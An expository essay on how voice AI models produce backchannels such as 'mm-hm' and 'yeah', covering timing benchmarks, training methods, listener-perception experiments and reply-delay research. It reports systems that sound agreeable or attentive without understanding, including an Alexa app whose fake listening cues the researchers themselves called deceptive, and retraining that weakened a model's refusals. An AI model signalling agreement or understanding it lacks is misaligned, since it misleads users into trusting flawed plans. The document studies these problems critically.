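The team tested whether people would accept the model's timing using 35 clips of human conversation, each 10 to 20 seconds long and containing one backchannel. Each clip had three versions: the original, one with the backchannel timed by PersonaPlex and its head, and one with the original backchannel moved to a random point. Twelve people, four per clip, rated how appropriate the backchannels were on a scale from 1 to 5. The human versions averaged 4.34, the model's 4.37 and the random ones 3.77. The difference between the human and model versions could easily be due to chance, but both scored clearly better than random placement.

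Random placement still scored well above the middle of the scale, probably because an "mm-hm" is acceptable at many points in a conversation. People who overhear an appropriate-sounding backchannel therefore have little evidence about what produced it. The raters weren't the speakers, and nobody asked them what the listener seemed to understand or think. The speakers had finished talking long before the model produced its response, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted.

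The model's choice of words was less human than its timing. "Yeah" made up roughly twice as large a share of the model's backchannels as of people's. When Züfle and colleagues restricted the model to wordings found in the training data, it sounded more natural, but "yeah" was just as common. Since "yeah" expresses agreement much more often than "mm-hm" does, a system can match people's timing and still sound more agreeable than they do. Adjusting the threshold can't correct this, because it changes only how often the model responds.

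### Rewarding good timing

Ohashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change the behaviour of Moshi and PersonaPlex without adding a head. The model was given a short clip from a human conversation and produced several continuations. A program scored each one, and training made the model more likely to respond in the ways that scored above the average for that clip. The team rewarded four behaviours: staying silent while the user paused, replying promptly at the end of a turn, giving backchannels at the right moments, and responding promptly when the user interrupted.

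The backchannel score compares the model's responses with those of the listener on the recording. Suppose the listener gave three backchannels and the model also gives three, two of which fall close enough to the listener's to count as matches. Two-thirds of the model's backchannels are correct, and it matched two-thirds of the listener's, so its score is 0.67. If the model also breaks in with a longer remark, that counts as another error and the score drops to 0.57.

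The program that calculates this score detects speech and measures how long it lasts, but does not recognise words, so a well-timed "exactly" scores the same as a well-timed "mm-hm". Ohashi and colleagues had a language model judge what the system said, because they knew that rewarding speed alone could make the content worse. But they applied this check only to replies at the end of a turn and after interruptions. For backchannels, they relied on a general penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would tend to preserve the original model's habits.

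Training can reward a voice model for what it says as well as when it speaks. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, trained a full-duplex model on more than 150,000 pairs of responses, after an AI system had judged the better response in each pair. The judgements covered both content and timing. In principle, a developer could use a similar method to penalise a "right" that follows a false claim.

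The choice of training recordings can affect how a model responds to harmful requests, as well as its timing. After reinforcement learning on the Fisher calls, PersonaPlex's score on a test of refusing such requests fell from 3.26 to 3.00. In one published example, the original model had already failed to refuse, but the retrained model answered with fragments such as "Yeah" and cooperative backchannels. Ohashi and colleagues attribute the drop to the friendly, casual style of the Fisher calls. There was no such drop when they used Seamless Interaction, a collection that includes both natural conversations and improvised scenes by professional actors. The drop was small and the explanation is only plausible, but training a model to sound like a good listener may change other behavior too.

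A language model scored these conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime played the user. Short sounds from the tested model tended to make GPT-Realtime stop talking, so the researchers muted the tested model whenever GPT-Realtime was speaking. GPT-Realtime therefore received no backchannels while it was speaking.

### What the standard benchmark counts

Full-Duplex-Bench allows a comparison between reinforcement learning and the separate head. Its first version plays 727 recorded clips to a model and measures how it responds. Ohashi and colleagues describe the measures, as does *DiffuPlex* (2026), a paper on another full-duplex system. The take-over rate is the share of clips in which the model produces a longer utterance, which is a mistake when the user is still talking. Backchannel frequency is the number of backchannels per second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the timing of the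 model's backchannels with that of human listeners' backchannels. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

The results for PersonaPlex are below, with frequencies converted to backchannels per minute. The take-over rates are for clips of natural conversation in which the user pauses but hasn't finished speaking.

| Version of PersonaPlex | Backchannels per minute | Difference from human timing | Take-overs at pauses |
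|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 0.841 | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on Fisher | 7.3 | 0.783 | 36% |
| With head, threshold set to match the human rate | 5.3 | 0.778 | 63% |
| With head, set for the most backchannels | 15.5 | 0.672 | 77% |

Both methods produced more backchannels and better timing, but with the head, the model would also have been more likely to take over when a caller paused to work out her interest payments. The take-over rate was already 62 per cent at the most cautious threshold, so much of the increase seems to come from the extra training that went with the head. F-Actor's take-over rate did not rise when the threshold matched the human rate.

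All the timing differences are closer to 1 than to 0, which seems to conflict with the raters' view that the model's backchannels were as appropriate as people's. But the two tests used different recordings. A model can also respond acceptably at points where the human listeners didn't respond, so a poor score on this measure doesn't show that users would find the timing odd.

The more serious limitation for the bank customer is that these measures do not account for a backchannel's content. The benchmark counts any sufficiently short one-word utterance as a backchannel, so "exactly" after a false claim could improve a model's frequency score. Developers do not always report even these figures. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a report on an open full-duplex model, uses the benchmark for pauses, turn-taking and interruptions but does not report how well the model produces backchannels.

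### Fitting the word to the conversation

Qian and Skantze (2026), in *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied how to choose a backchannel's word and intonation, which most earlier research had neglected in favour of timing. They first trained language models on transcripts of the Fisher calls. They then trained a second system to place each backchannel close to the conversation it came from, in a mathematical space where a shorter distance means a better fit. The system used the transcript up to the backchannel and the last second of the speaker's voice.

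The best system predicted backchannels more accurately when it had more of the earlier conversation. It ranked a large set of recorded backchannels by how well they fitted, and put the one the listener had actually used in the top tenth 39.9 per cent of the time when given one turn and 49.8 per cent when given five, compared with 10 per cent by chance. What people say as listeners therefore depends on more than the last few words they heard, and a model needs to take more of the conversation into account to imitate them well.

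Qian and Skantze also compared their system with 100 native speakers of American English. Each person heard a single turn and three possible backchannels, one of them real, and rated how well each one fitted. The real one received the highest average rating only 47.4 per cent of the time. The system picked it out in 62.0 per cent of cases when given the same single turn, and in 72.3 per cent when given five turns. Qian and Skantze suggest that several responses may suit the same moment, so the real one isn't the only right answer. They don't conclude that the system understands conversation better than people do.

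The same participants rated how positive each response sounded, from 1 to 5. "Mhm" averaged 2.92, "yeah" 3.14, "right" 3.30 and "exactly" 3.96. Jurafsky and colleagues found the same order for expressing agreement, although sounding positive is not the same as agreeing. Ratings for each word varied a good deal with how the speaker said it.

A voice assistant could use a system like this to avoid an enthusiastic "wow" in the middle of a sad story, but the system would not stop it from confirming a mistake. After "they only keep three months' interest", the best match is whatever people on the telephone tend to say after such a remark, which could well be "right". The assistant would have to check the bond's terms to know that "right" is misleading.

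### Whether the next turn fits

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave consistently after a backchannel. They ran 14 full-duplex models, ten open and four closed, on a benchmark of 4,691 cases from casual conversation, meetings, customer service and interviews. Just over half the cases came from real recordings. The benchmark covers eight actions, including giving backchannels, waiting through a pause and interrupting. For each action, it measures immediate execution (whether the model does the right thing at the time) and follow-through (whether its later behaviour fits).

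To pass the first test for backchannels, a model had to respond with at most three words while the user was talking. One AI judge checked that this was a real backchannel and not the start of a turn. Another judged from the sound whether it was affirmative, like "yeah", or uncertain, like "hmm?", and this had to match what the situation called for. If the model passed, GPT-5.4 judged whether its later speech was consistent with the understanding or attitude the backchannel had expressed. The model could change its position if the user said something in between that justified the change.

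| Model | Successful backchannels | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Raon-SpeechChat (open) | 31.0% | 54 of 124 |
| Moshi (open) | 6.2% | 15 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime (closed) | 3.8% | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (closed) | 1.0% | 2 of 4 |
| Grok Voice (closed) | 0.8% | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (closed) | 0.2% | 1 of 1 |

Raon-SpeechChat, which was trained with a dedicated backchannel token, did much better than the other eight open models, which succeeded in 2.5 per cent of cases or fewer. It followed through in 43.5 per cent of its successes, so it passed both tests in about one case in seven. The closed models gave too few successful backchannels for their follow-through rates to mean much. For example, GPT-Realtime-2.1's 100 per cent rate is based on a single case.

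Raon-SpeechChat's failure rates show that sounding like a listener and behaving like one afterwards are different abilities, but they don't show how often users heard agreement that the model later took back. The benchmark counts a model as failing to follow through if it says nothing afterwards, although silence doesn't contradict an earlier "mm-hm". It also groups acknowledgement, understanding and agreement together as "affirmative". An assistant that says "mm-hm" to the bank customer and later corrects her figure has been consistent, but one that says "right" and then corrects her has contradicted itself. The judge might distinguish these cases individually, but the published rates don't separate them.

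The results for closed models are also out of date. Dong and colleagues tested them between 6 and 13 September 2026. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers that week, but the study did not include it, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemini Live. GPT-Live gives backchannels by design, so its success rate could be very different from GPT-Realtime-2.1's, and its follow-through could be better or worse.

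The benchmark also tests the reverse situation, in which the model is speaking and the user gives the backchannel. Ten of the models could take part in this test, which Dong and colleagues call Hold Floor. The models usually kept talking after a short signal from the user, but they rarely adjusted when it meant something other than "go on". When the signal did mean "go on", they kept talking in 90.5 per cent of cases on average, and what they said next was appropriate in 73.3 per cent of those. When the user sounded confused, they kept talking in 88.9 per cent of cases but simplified their explanation in only 5.7 per cent of those. When the user had already got the point, they cut the explanation short only 4.5 per cent of the time.

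The models did no better when they needed to interrupt. In these cases the user was struggling with something or describing a dangerous plan, and the model had to break in at least a second before the user finished. The four closed models did so in between 0 and 8.8 per cent of cases. Moshi did so in 67.5 per cent, but it never addressed the problem. When the user needed help, it typically interrupted about seven and a half seconds before the point marked in the benchmark as giving a reason to interrupt.

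The models in this test almost never interrupted usefully, so a caller who got through her whole plan without a useful interruption would have learned almost nothing about whether the plan was sound. The bank customer, however, took the lack of an objection as a good sign.

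## Feeling understood by a machine

The bank customer first took the assistant's "mm-hm" as a sign that it had followed her plan, and then as approval. Psychologists have a fairly exact account of what it takes for one person to know that another has understood. Since 2022, several experiments have tested whether people feel listened to by a machine that makes the right sounds, including one in which the machine did not process their speech at all.

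### What counts as being understood

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that telling somebody something takes more than saying it clearly. The speaker and listener must also both come to believe that the listener has understood it, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They call the process of reaching this shared belief grounding, and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it.

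In one British conversation they analysed, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other person says "pardon", hears the question again and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man can be confident that the listener has understood his question only once he hears this answer. If the answer had been "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have known that the listener thought he was asking about Norman's pay.

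Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence of a listener's understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples show what each might sound like from a clerk in the bank call.

| Kind of evidence | What the clerk might do |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Stay on the line without seeming distracted |
| A relevant next step | "How much do you still owe on the car?" |
| Acknowledgement | "Mm-hm" or "I see" |
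| Demonstration | "So you'd clear the loan now and buy another bond in the spring" |
| Word-for-word repetition | "Three months' interest" |

A clerk can show understanding by paraphrasing the plan or by asking a question that makes sense only to someone who has followed it. Saying "mm-hm" or "I see" only claims understanding. If the clerk has misunderstood, a paraphrase can reveal it. In another of the conversations, a man asks who evaluates a property, meaning who decides the asking price, and his partner mentions the building society's surveyor. Her answer lets him notice the misunderstanding and correct it, which an "mm" would not have done.

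The ranking is only rough. Repeating "three months' interest" proves that the clerk heard the words, but he could do that without knowing what the penalty is for. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call a relevant next turn "an excellent piece of positive evidence", although it stands below "uh huh" in the earlier list. The property conversation supports their view, since the answer exposed the mistake. They treat a continuer as a sign that listeners *think* they have understood, so a clerk who has misheard the caller can say "uh huh" sincerely.

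How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. Axelsson, Buschmeier and Skantze (2022), in *Modeling Feedback in Interaction With Conversational Agents*, compare asking someone to pass the milk with asking someone to delete a computer file. A misunderstanding about the milk is easy to fix, so people can skip checking. Before deleting the file, they will probably make sure they mean the same one. Cashing in a bond is more like deleting a file, so by ordinary standards the bank customer should have wanted more than "mm-hm" before telling the assistant to go ahead.

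Axelsson and colleagues also describe four levels on which a listener can respond: being in contact, perceiving the words, understanding them, and accepting what the speaker proposes. Evidence of one level is also evidence of every level below it. If the clerk accepts the plan, the caller can infer that he heard and understood it. The inference doesn't work upwards, so the bank customer was wrong to infer acceptance from contact.

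This mistake is easier to make on the telephone, because the caller can't see whether the listener looks puzzled. Clark and Schaefer cite a count in which people explicitly acknowledged an answer, with "m" for example, 50 per cent of the time on the telephone and 36 per cent face to face. Callers are used to getting much of their evidence that they are understood from small sounds.

### Hearing the words without following the story

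Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, tested what happens when a listener pays close attention to a speaker's words but not to their meaning. They asked pairs of strangers, sitting face to face, to tell each other about a close call, and classed the listeners' responses as generic or specific. Generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", would suit almost any story. Specific responses, such as wincing, looking frightened or supplying the speaker's next phrase, fit only a particular moment in the story being told.

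In the first experiment, some listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while the other person told a story. These listeners responded less, and independent raters judged the stories they heard to be less well told, with an average score of 2.15 out of 5 compared with 3.10. But the storytellers had heard the instructions, so they may have made less effort because they knew the listener was distracted.

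The second experiment removed this problem. Twelve listeners had to be ready to summarise the story. Another twelve counted the words that began with *t*, pressing a hidden button for each one. The storytellers knew only that the listener would be listening for something. The counters gave 0.08 specific responses a minute, compared with 2.21 for the other listeners. Their generic responses fell much less, to about 80 per cent of the usual rate. A few counters gave a great many generic responses.

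These rates give a rough idea of how well a speaker could judge a listener's attention from each kind of response. Listeners who were following the story gave specific responses about 28 times as often as those who were counting, but generic responses only about 1.25 times as often. The first figure is very approximate because the counters gave so few specific responses. An "mhm" was therefore almost no help in telling the two kinds of listener apart, and Bavelas and colleagues note that the counters' generic responses were well timed. They also warn against treating "mhm" as a sign of inattention, since attentive listeners gave far more generic responses than specific ones.

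The stories told to the counters also had worse endings. Analysts found an average of 2.25 faults per ending, such as stopping abruptly or rambling on, compared with 0.40 for stories told to the other listeners. One skilled storyteller described running from a falling tree, which clipped his foot "like a whip". His listener nodded slightly and smiled. The storyteller then lost his fluency, said he didn't know how exciting this was, and explained that they had been running for their lives.

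Bavelas and colleagues assigned the tasks at random, so the experiment shows that distracting the listener made the stories worse, but not that the missing winces and gasps were the reason. A faltering story also gives a listener less to react to, so each person's behaviour affects the other's, and the researchers knew of no statistical method that could separate the two effects.

In *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development*, Tolins and Fox Tree (2014) found that storytellers tend to go on to a new event after a generic backchannel and to expand on the last one after a specific response. If people treat voice assistants in the same way, a run of generic "mm-hm"s would move the bank customer from the bond to the loan to the spring without dwelling on the penalty, the part of her plan that most needs checking.

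### An Alexa that understood nothing

In *Alexa as an Active Listener*, Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether backchannels alone make a machine seem to listen. They built two versions of an app for Amazon's Alexa smart speaker. Both asked four questions, two about work and two about personal choices and relationships, and left the user time to talk. One version stayed silent during the answers. The other softly said things like "hm", "yeah", "go on" or "I see" after preset pauses of 7 to 50 seconds. The app did not record or analyse the user's speech, so it could not tell what the user was saying or whether they were speaking at all.

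The researchers first tried to fit the responses to the user's mood, but Alexa processed long answers too slowly. The preset version also protected privacy, because no personal information had to leave the room. Forty people each talked to Alexa alone, 20 with each version. They did not know the purpose of the study or how the two versions differed.

Afterwards they rated Alexa as a listener on a 10-point scale. The average was 2.56 for the silent version and 3.91 for the one with backchannels, a statistically significant difference. The scale included an item on whether Alexa "delivered a sense of agreement for what I was saying when appropriate". The published figures combine all the items, so they don't show whether people felt that Alexa agreed with them more or only that it listened better. Both averages are low, so people rated Alexa a poor listener even with backchannels.

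The backchannels also made Alexa more annoying. Agreement that the way Alexa talked was irritating rose from 2.25 to 3.70, slightly more than the listening score rose. One participant said that Alexa responded "like it was a real person". Another found an "okay" jarring, "because I thought I had done something to trigger her". Yet five people who used the silent version said they would have liked some sign that Alexa was listening.

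The people who heard backchannels didn't report more emotional support, talk for longer or use more words. According to the abstract, backchannels led people to use more positive words, but a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference. The groups did differ in negative words, which made up 0.70 per cent of what people said with backchannels and 0.40 per cent without, or about two extra words per person. People may have opened up about their troubles, or they may have been irritated. The difference could also be due to chance, as Cho and colleagues compared the groups on 15 such outcomes.

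The claim about positive words comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, backchannels raised the listening score by 1.35 points, and each extra point went with 0.44 points more emotional support. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.6 points. But the estimated effect of backchannels through all other routes was −0.81 points, so the total effect on emotional support was about −0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

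The indirect effect is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned people to a version of Alexa but couldn't control whether they felt listened to. Someone who enjoys talking to gadgets might rate Alexa highly both as a listener and as a source of support, without either feeling causing the other. The experiment is therefore evidence that meaningless backchannels can make a machine seem to listen better, but only weak evidence that they make people feel supported.

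### An avatar and a robot

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, found no such benefit with a more capable system. Their animated avatar talked with 36 people aged 18 to 25 about stressful events. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote its replies based on the conversation and the user's facial expression. Each participant tried three versions of the avatar: one that kept still while listening, one that nodded and gestured, and one that nodded, gestured and said "mhm".

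The third avatar gave about 8.2 backchannels a minute while the user was speaking, a rate the researchers took from recordings of young adults. The intervals were somewhat irregular and did not depend on what the user was saying. Users pressed a button to start and end their turns, so the avatar did not have to detect when they had finished.

The three versions of the avatar did not differ significantly in rapport, perceived empathy or engagement. Fourteen people liked the nodding avatar best, 12 the still one and 8 the one that said "mhm", while two noticed no difference. Thirteen appreciated the "mhm", and one of them felt the avatar was "actually listening". Fifteen had mixed feelings or disliked it. One felt "constantly getting cut off", and another said the sound made the avatar seem more synthetic, "since I knew this wasn't honest feedback".

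Women gave the avatar higher ratings for rapport and empathy than men did, including when it kept still. Maltz and Borker proposed that women hear "mhm" as attention and men hear it as agreement. If so, "mhm" might affect women and men differently, but the study found no sign of this. However, the researchers did not ask participants what they took "mhm" to mean.

Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, separated claiming to understand from showing it. They recruited 65 adults to answer nine personal questions from a Furhat robot, and analysed data from 60 of them, 20 in each of three groups. In the first group, the robot only asked the questions. In the second, it also gave backchannels, timed by the speaker's pitch and pauses. A language model classed what the person said as positive, neutral or negative, and the robot responded with something like "oh wow!", "uh-huh" or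 "oh no...". In the third, the robot gave the same kinds of backchannel and followed each answer with a short reply that paraphrased it and acknowledged the person's feelings.

Participants rated how attentive the robot seemed on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.45 without backchannels and 2.60 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose to 3.40 when the robot also used paraphrases. One person in that group said the robot was "actually trying to get to know me", although it asked everybody the same nine questions. No group heard paraphrases without backchannels, so the paraphrases may have raised the rating on their own or only in combination with backchannels.

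An "oh no" is a specific response in the sense of Bavelas and colleagues. Between people, it is good evidence that the listener is following, because someone who isn't can't easily say it at the right moment. The robot only had to sort speech into three moods to produce it. People don't seem to have given the robot much credit for these responses, and one member of the group that heard only backchannels said that it "didn't really seem to pay attention to what I said".

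Yet the backchannels did affect how people behaved. Software that measured facial expressions gave a median engagement score of 17 without backchannels and 44 with them, and adding paraphrases did not raise it further. People may have been reacting to the robot's own face, which changed expression with each backchannel. Their faces became livelier, but they did not think the robot was listening better. Neither the backchannels nor the paraphrases significantly changed perceived empathy, closeness or trust.

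### Why the results differ

Backchannels alone did not significantly increase empathy, rapport or emotional support in any of the three experiments. The results differ mainly on whether backchannels make a machine seem to listen.

| Study | When the backchannels came | What else the system said | Result for backchannels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | After preset pauses of 7 to 50 seconds | Four fixed questions | Listening score up from 2.56 to 3.91 out of 10 |
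| Tran and colleagues | After cues in pitch and pauses | Nine fixed questions | Attention score up from 2.45 to 2.60 out of 4, not significant |
| Gedeus and colleagues | About every seven seconds of speech | Replies fitted to the conversation | No significant effect on rapport, empathy or engagement |

Chance could explain much of the difference between Alexa and the robot. Measured in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the ratings varied, the increase was 0.74 for Alexa and 0.21 for the robot. With only 20 people in each group, either figure could be wrong by about 0.6, so a true effect of 0.4 would fit both experiments. The avatar study was more sensitive because each person tried every version, but it measured rapport, empathy and engagement, without a separate score for listening.

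The quality of the spoken replies probably also matters. A silent Alexa could leave people for up to several minutes with no sign that it was still working, so even a random "hm" was some indication that it was. At the end of every turn, the avatar replied to what people had said, which is much better evidence of understanding than "mhm". Gedeus and colleagues suggest that these replies were meaningful enough to make the listening signals unimportant. The button may have had a similar effect, since people who have just pressed it have less need for a sound confirming that the system is recording.

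The avatar and the robot also had faces. The still avatar kept looking at the user, and 25 of the 36 participants spoke well of the nods. Between people, nods can express sympathy with a speaker's attitude as well as attention. Callers to a bank see no gaze or nods, so their situation is closer to the Alexa experiment in this respect. But the replies of a current telephone agent are much closer in quality to the avatar's.

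Poor timing is the most likely cause of the complaints about interruption. Alexa and the avatar both backchanneled on a schedule, whereas raters judged the timing that Züfle and colleagues' model learned as appropriate as a person's. Current models should therefore irritate people less. They may also be more convincing, because an "mhm" in the wrong place is one of the few clues that nobody is following. But no one has repeated the Alexa experiment with a model that times its backchannels well.

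### Feeling understood and being understood

Paraphrases impressed people more than backchannels did, but in *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), feeling understood was only loosely related to whether the system had understood the person. Nineteen people completed 1,093 sessions with an AI companion over two weeks. They described something that had happened to them in each session, and rated how pleasant, aroused and in control they felt on scales from 1 to 9. The system also estimated these ratings but did not show its estimates to the user.

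The estimates were off by an average of 1.2 points for pleasantness and 1.65 for arousal, and the arousal estimates bore little relation to what people reported. People still rated the companion 5.45 out of 7 for understanding, and their ratings had little to do with the accuracy of the estimates. They felt understood because of the conversation. Fourteen of the 19 valued the companion's clarifying and follow-up questions, and one felt that it had a good grasp after "going back and forth three, four times".

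The feeling of being understood may still have had some basis. A friend may know exactly why someone is upset about an exam and still misjudge how upset they are. People also noticed and corrected the companion's mistakes about the situation, earlier conversations and the kind of help they wanted. They typed their descriptions in most sessions, and the study did not test backchannels. But the result shows that a high score for feeling understood can't replace checking what the system got right.

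In the bank call, the assistant could let the caller check whether it had followed her by asking a question that depends on the details, such as whether she would still want to cash in the bond if the penalty were six months' interest. She would also learn something about the penalty. A general question such as "And how do you feel about that?" might make her feel just as well understood, but the assistant could ask it without knowing that she had a bond.

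### Whether the user is deceived

Critics could argue that the Alexa app deceived its users, because a listener who says "I see" claims to understand, and the app understood nothing. Cho and colleagues themselves write that such responses are "a form of deception". They compare their app to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, warned of "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

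Some backchannels imply understanding more strongly than others. "I see" plainly implies it. "Hm" implies it only weakly, because the listener passes up a chance to ask a question, and "go on" doesn't imply it at all. The app used all three, while the avatar said only "mhm", so it is harder to criticize the avatar for implying that it understood.

The Alexa app certainly understood nothing. Most current voice models do process what the user says and can often use it in a sensible reply. An "mm-hm" from one of these models may accompany real understanding, but it is poor evidence of it, because the model might have made the same sound at the same moment even if it had misunderstood. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the model that gave the most successful backchannels followed through on fewer than half of them.

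The conclusion also requires that someone believed something false. An average listening score of 3.91 out of 10 suggests that many of the Alexa users weren't deceived, and the person who called the avatar's "mhm" dishonest clearly wasn't. Some people may have enjoyed the sounds without believing anything particular about them. One Alexa user said that "even imagining that something is listening to you" could help a person reflect.

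Cho and colleagues offer a similar defence. Their participants knew that they were talking to a device, and some found it easier to open up for that reason. This answers the charge that the app was passed off as a person, but not the charge that its listening was faked, because people can know that Alexa is a machine without knowing whether it is processing their words. Alexa normally processes what people say to it, so the participants had good reason to assume that it was doing so here. The participant who said that it had responded to what he was saying was mistaken, even though he knew it was a machine.

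The charge of deception therefore holds for the Alexa app, at least for "I see" and for the users who believed it. Their mistake could also have been dangerous because, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, a system like theirs can't detect when a user plans to harm themselves. It could have answered such a disclosure with "go on".

The charge is harder to make against a bank's assistant that says a flat "mm-hm" and has processed the caller's words. The caller is right that it is a machine and probably right that it has registered her plan. Knowing that it is a machine may even add to her confusion. People expect computers to be good at working out interest and penalties, so she may assume it has already calculated them.

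## Reply speed and silence as signs of agreement

When a bank customer explains her plan and asks the voice assistant to go ahead, she notices how long it takes to answer as well as what it says. A friend who says "sure" at once sounds keener than one who pauses for a second first, and the pause is often a fair sign of doubt. Callers tend to interpret a machine's delays the same way, although those delays have quite different causes.

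### Quick acceptances and slow refusals

In conversation analysis, accepting an invitation or agreeing with an opinion is normally a "preferred" response, while refusing or disagreeing is "dispreferred". The terms describe social norms, not private wishes, so accepting a dinner invitation is the preferred response even for someone who dreads going. People tend to give preferred responses promptly and plainly, and to delay and soften dispreferred ones. Anita Pomerantz described this pattern for agreement and disagreement in *Agreeing and disagreeing with assessments* (1984).

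*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) contrasts two replies to invitations in a single telephone call. When Rose asks why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes, Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has finished. When Rose then invites her for coffee that same morning, Bea begins with "well", calls the offer awfully sweet, and says she doesn't think she can make it because she has an advertisement in the paper and must stay near the phone.

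Silence can signal a negative answer before anyone gives one. In one of Pomerantz's examples, a speaker asks "D'they have a good cook there?" and hears nothing for 1.7 seconds. The speaker then asks "Nothing special?", and the other person says "No". The speaker had evidently guessed the answer from the silence, and the new wording let the other person give it as an agreement.

### How long a pause has to be

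A second of silence sounds long because the usual gap is so short. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), by Tanya Stivers and colleagues, found that speakers of all ten languages it compared avoided both overlap and silence. According to a summary of the results in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, answers to yes-or-no questions came after 208 milliseconds on average. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469. Answers that confirmed what the questioner had suggested came sooner than answers that didn't.

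Average gaps vary with the method and the community, so a pause that would worry an American caller may be ordinary elsewhere. *Human turn-taking development*, a review, cites a later study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half the silences in recordings of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, lasted more than 0.9 seconds.

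Averages can also be misleading, because a few very slow refusals raise the average delay for all refusals. Kendrick and Torreira therefore looked at the distribution of delays in 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions from recorded telephone calls. Of these, 123 were acceptances and 72 were refusals. Measured to the first word, the most common delay was about 250 milliseconds for both, and three-quarters of the refusals began within 700 milliseconds, so a quick reply was not necessarily an acceptance.

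Long delays were more informative. Kendrick and Torreira's percentages imply that 29 replies began after more than 700 milliseconds. Eighteen of these were refusals, nine were acceptances with some reservation ("Yes, as far as I know"), and only two were plain acceptances.

Even so, some of the fastest replies were refusals. When Leslie offers Joy frozen fruit in return for a favour, Joy replies just before Leslie finishes: "Oh Les for goodness sake no". A slow, careful refusal might have suggested that Joy was tempted. Kendrick and Torreira conclude that delay is more closely associated with hedging than with refusal itself. The opening word was also a clue, since 78 per cent of replies that began with "well" were refusals, compared with 21 per cent of those that began without "well", "um" or an audible breath.

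Listeners seem to interpret a delayed reply as a sign of reluctance. In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions* (Roberts, Francis and Morgan, 2006), people heard simulated calls between friends in which one answered "yeah" or "sure" after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. With each increase in the pause, listeners thought the speaker was less willing to grant a request and agreed less strongly with an opinion. The length of the pause affected these judgments more than the pitch of the word did.

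Roberts and Francis later varied the pause in steps of 100 milliseconds to find where this change begins. Kendrick and Torreira report that ratings of willingness in that study hardly differed between 200 and 700 milliseconds, then dropped significantly between 700 and 800. Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, found a threshold of about 600 milliseconds among 28 German listeners. Those listeners' judgements also depended on how fast people were talking and whether the pause contained silence, breathing or café noise.

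The length of the pause before a reply affects which answer listeners expect. In *The significance of silence*, researchers recorded participants' brain activity while they listened to short dialogues. A "no" after 300 milliseconds produced a larger N400, a brain response associated with unexpected words, than a "yes" after the same pause. When the pause lasted one second, the difference disappeared. The listeners no longer expected a "yes", though they did not necessarily expect a "no".

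That caution was reasonable, because a delay can also mean that the other person hasn't heard or understood. Kendrick (2015) examined 169 queries such as "huh?" or "who?" in face-to-face conversations and found that they most often came after about 700 milliseconds. A caller who hears that much silence from a human clerk has reason to suspect a problem, but the problem could be the line, her wording or her plan.

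### Fast replies and feeling connected

Reply speed affects how people feel about a conversation even when nobody has made a request. Templeton, Chang and colleagues, in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 students, most of them strangers. The students enjoyed conversations with faster replies more and felt more connected to their partners, and their partner's speed mattered more than their own.

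Good conversations may make people reply faster, so the team also edited the gaps between turns. They took six short clips with an average gap of 279 milliseconds and made two versions of each, one with gaps a fifth as long and another with gaps twice as long. When 450 people heard the clips, they thought the speakers felt more connected in the fast versions than in the originals. Doubling the gaps made the speakers seem to enjoy themselves less, but did not significantly reduce how connected they seemed.

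A person has to follow the other's sentence closely to answer within a quarter of a second. Templeton and colleagues call such quick replies an "honest" signal that people cannot fake, because nobody can consciously control timing at that scale. But the researchers faked the signal with editing software, and their listeners believed it. A developer can do something similar in a live call by making a voice model answer faster.

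However, quick replies can signal connection without signaling agreement. The students were making polite conversation, and Templeton and colleagues point out that people also reply quickly when they argue. The relationship matters too, as the title of a later study indicates: *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. A caller and a bank's assistant are closer to strangers than to friends, so the caller may well notice the assistant's pauses.

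### The same "sure" after 200 and 900 milliseconds

Suppose the bank customer asks a human clerk, "Can you pay off the loan today?", and he says "sure". If he answers after 200 milliseconds, she has no reason to hear reluctance, but if he takes 900, she might do well to ask whether there is a problem. In Kendrick and Torreira's recordings, only about 2 of the 27 acceptances that began within 100 milliseconds came with reservations, but 9 of the 11 that began after 700 did. Those reservations usually also showed in the speaker's words or tone, so a late but otherwise ordinary "sure" is weaker evidence of reluctance than these figures suggest.

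Suppose the bank's assistant gives both replies, on different days. The table shows how the time before each reply might break down, with made-up figures in milliseconds.

| Cause of the delay | Fast "sure" | Slow "sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to be certain that she has finished | 50 | 500 |
| Producing the first sound | 100 | 220 |
| Sending audio over the network | 50 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 900 |

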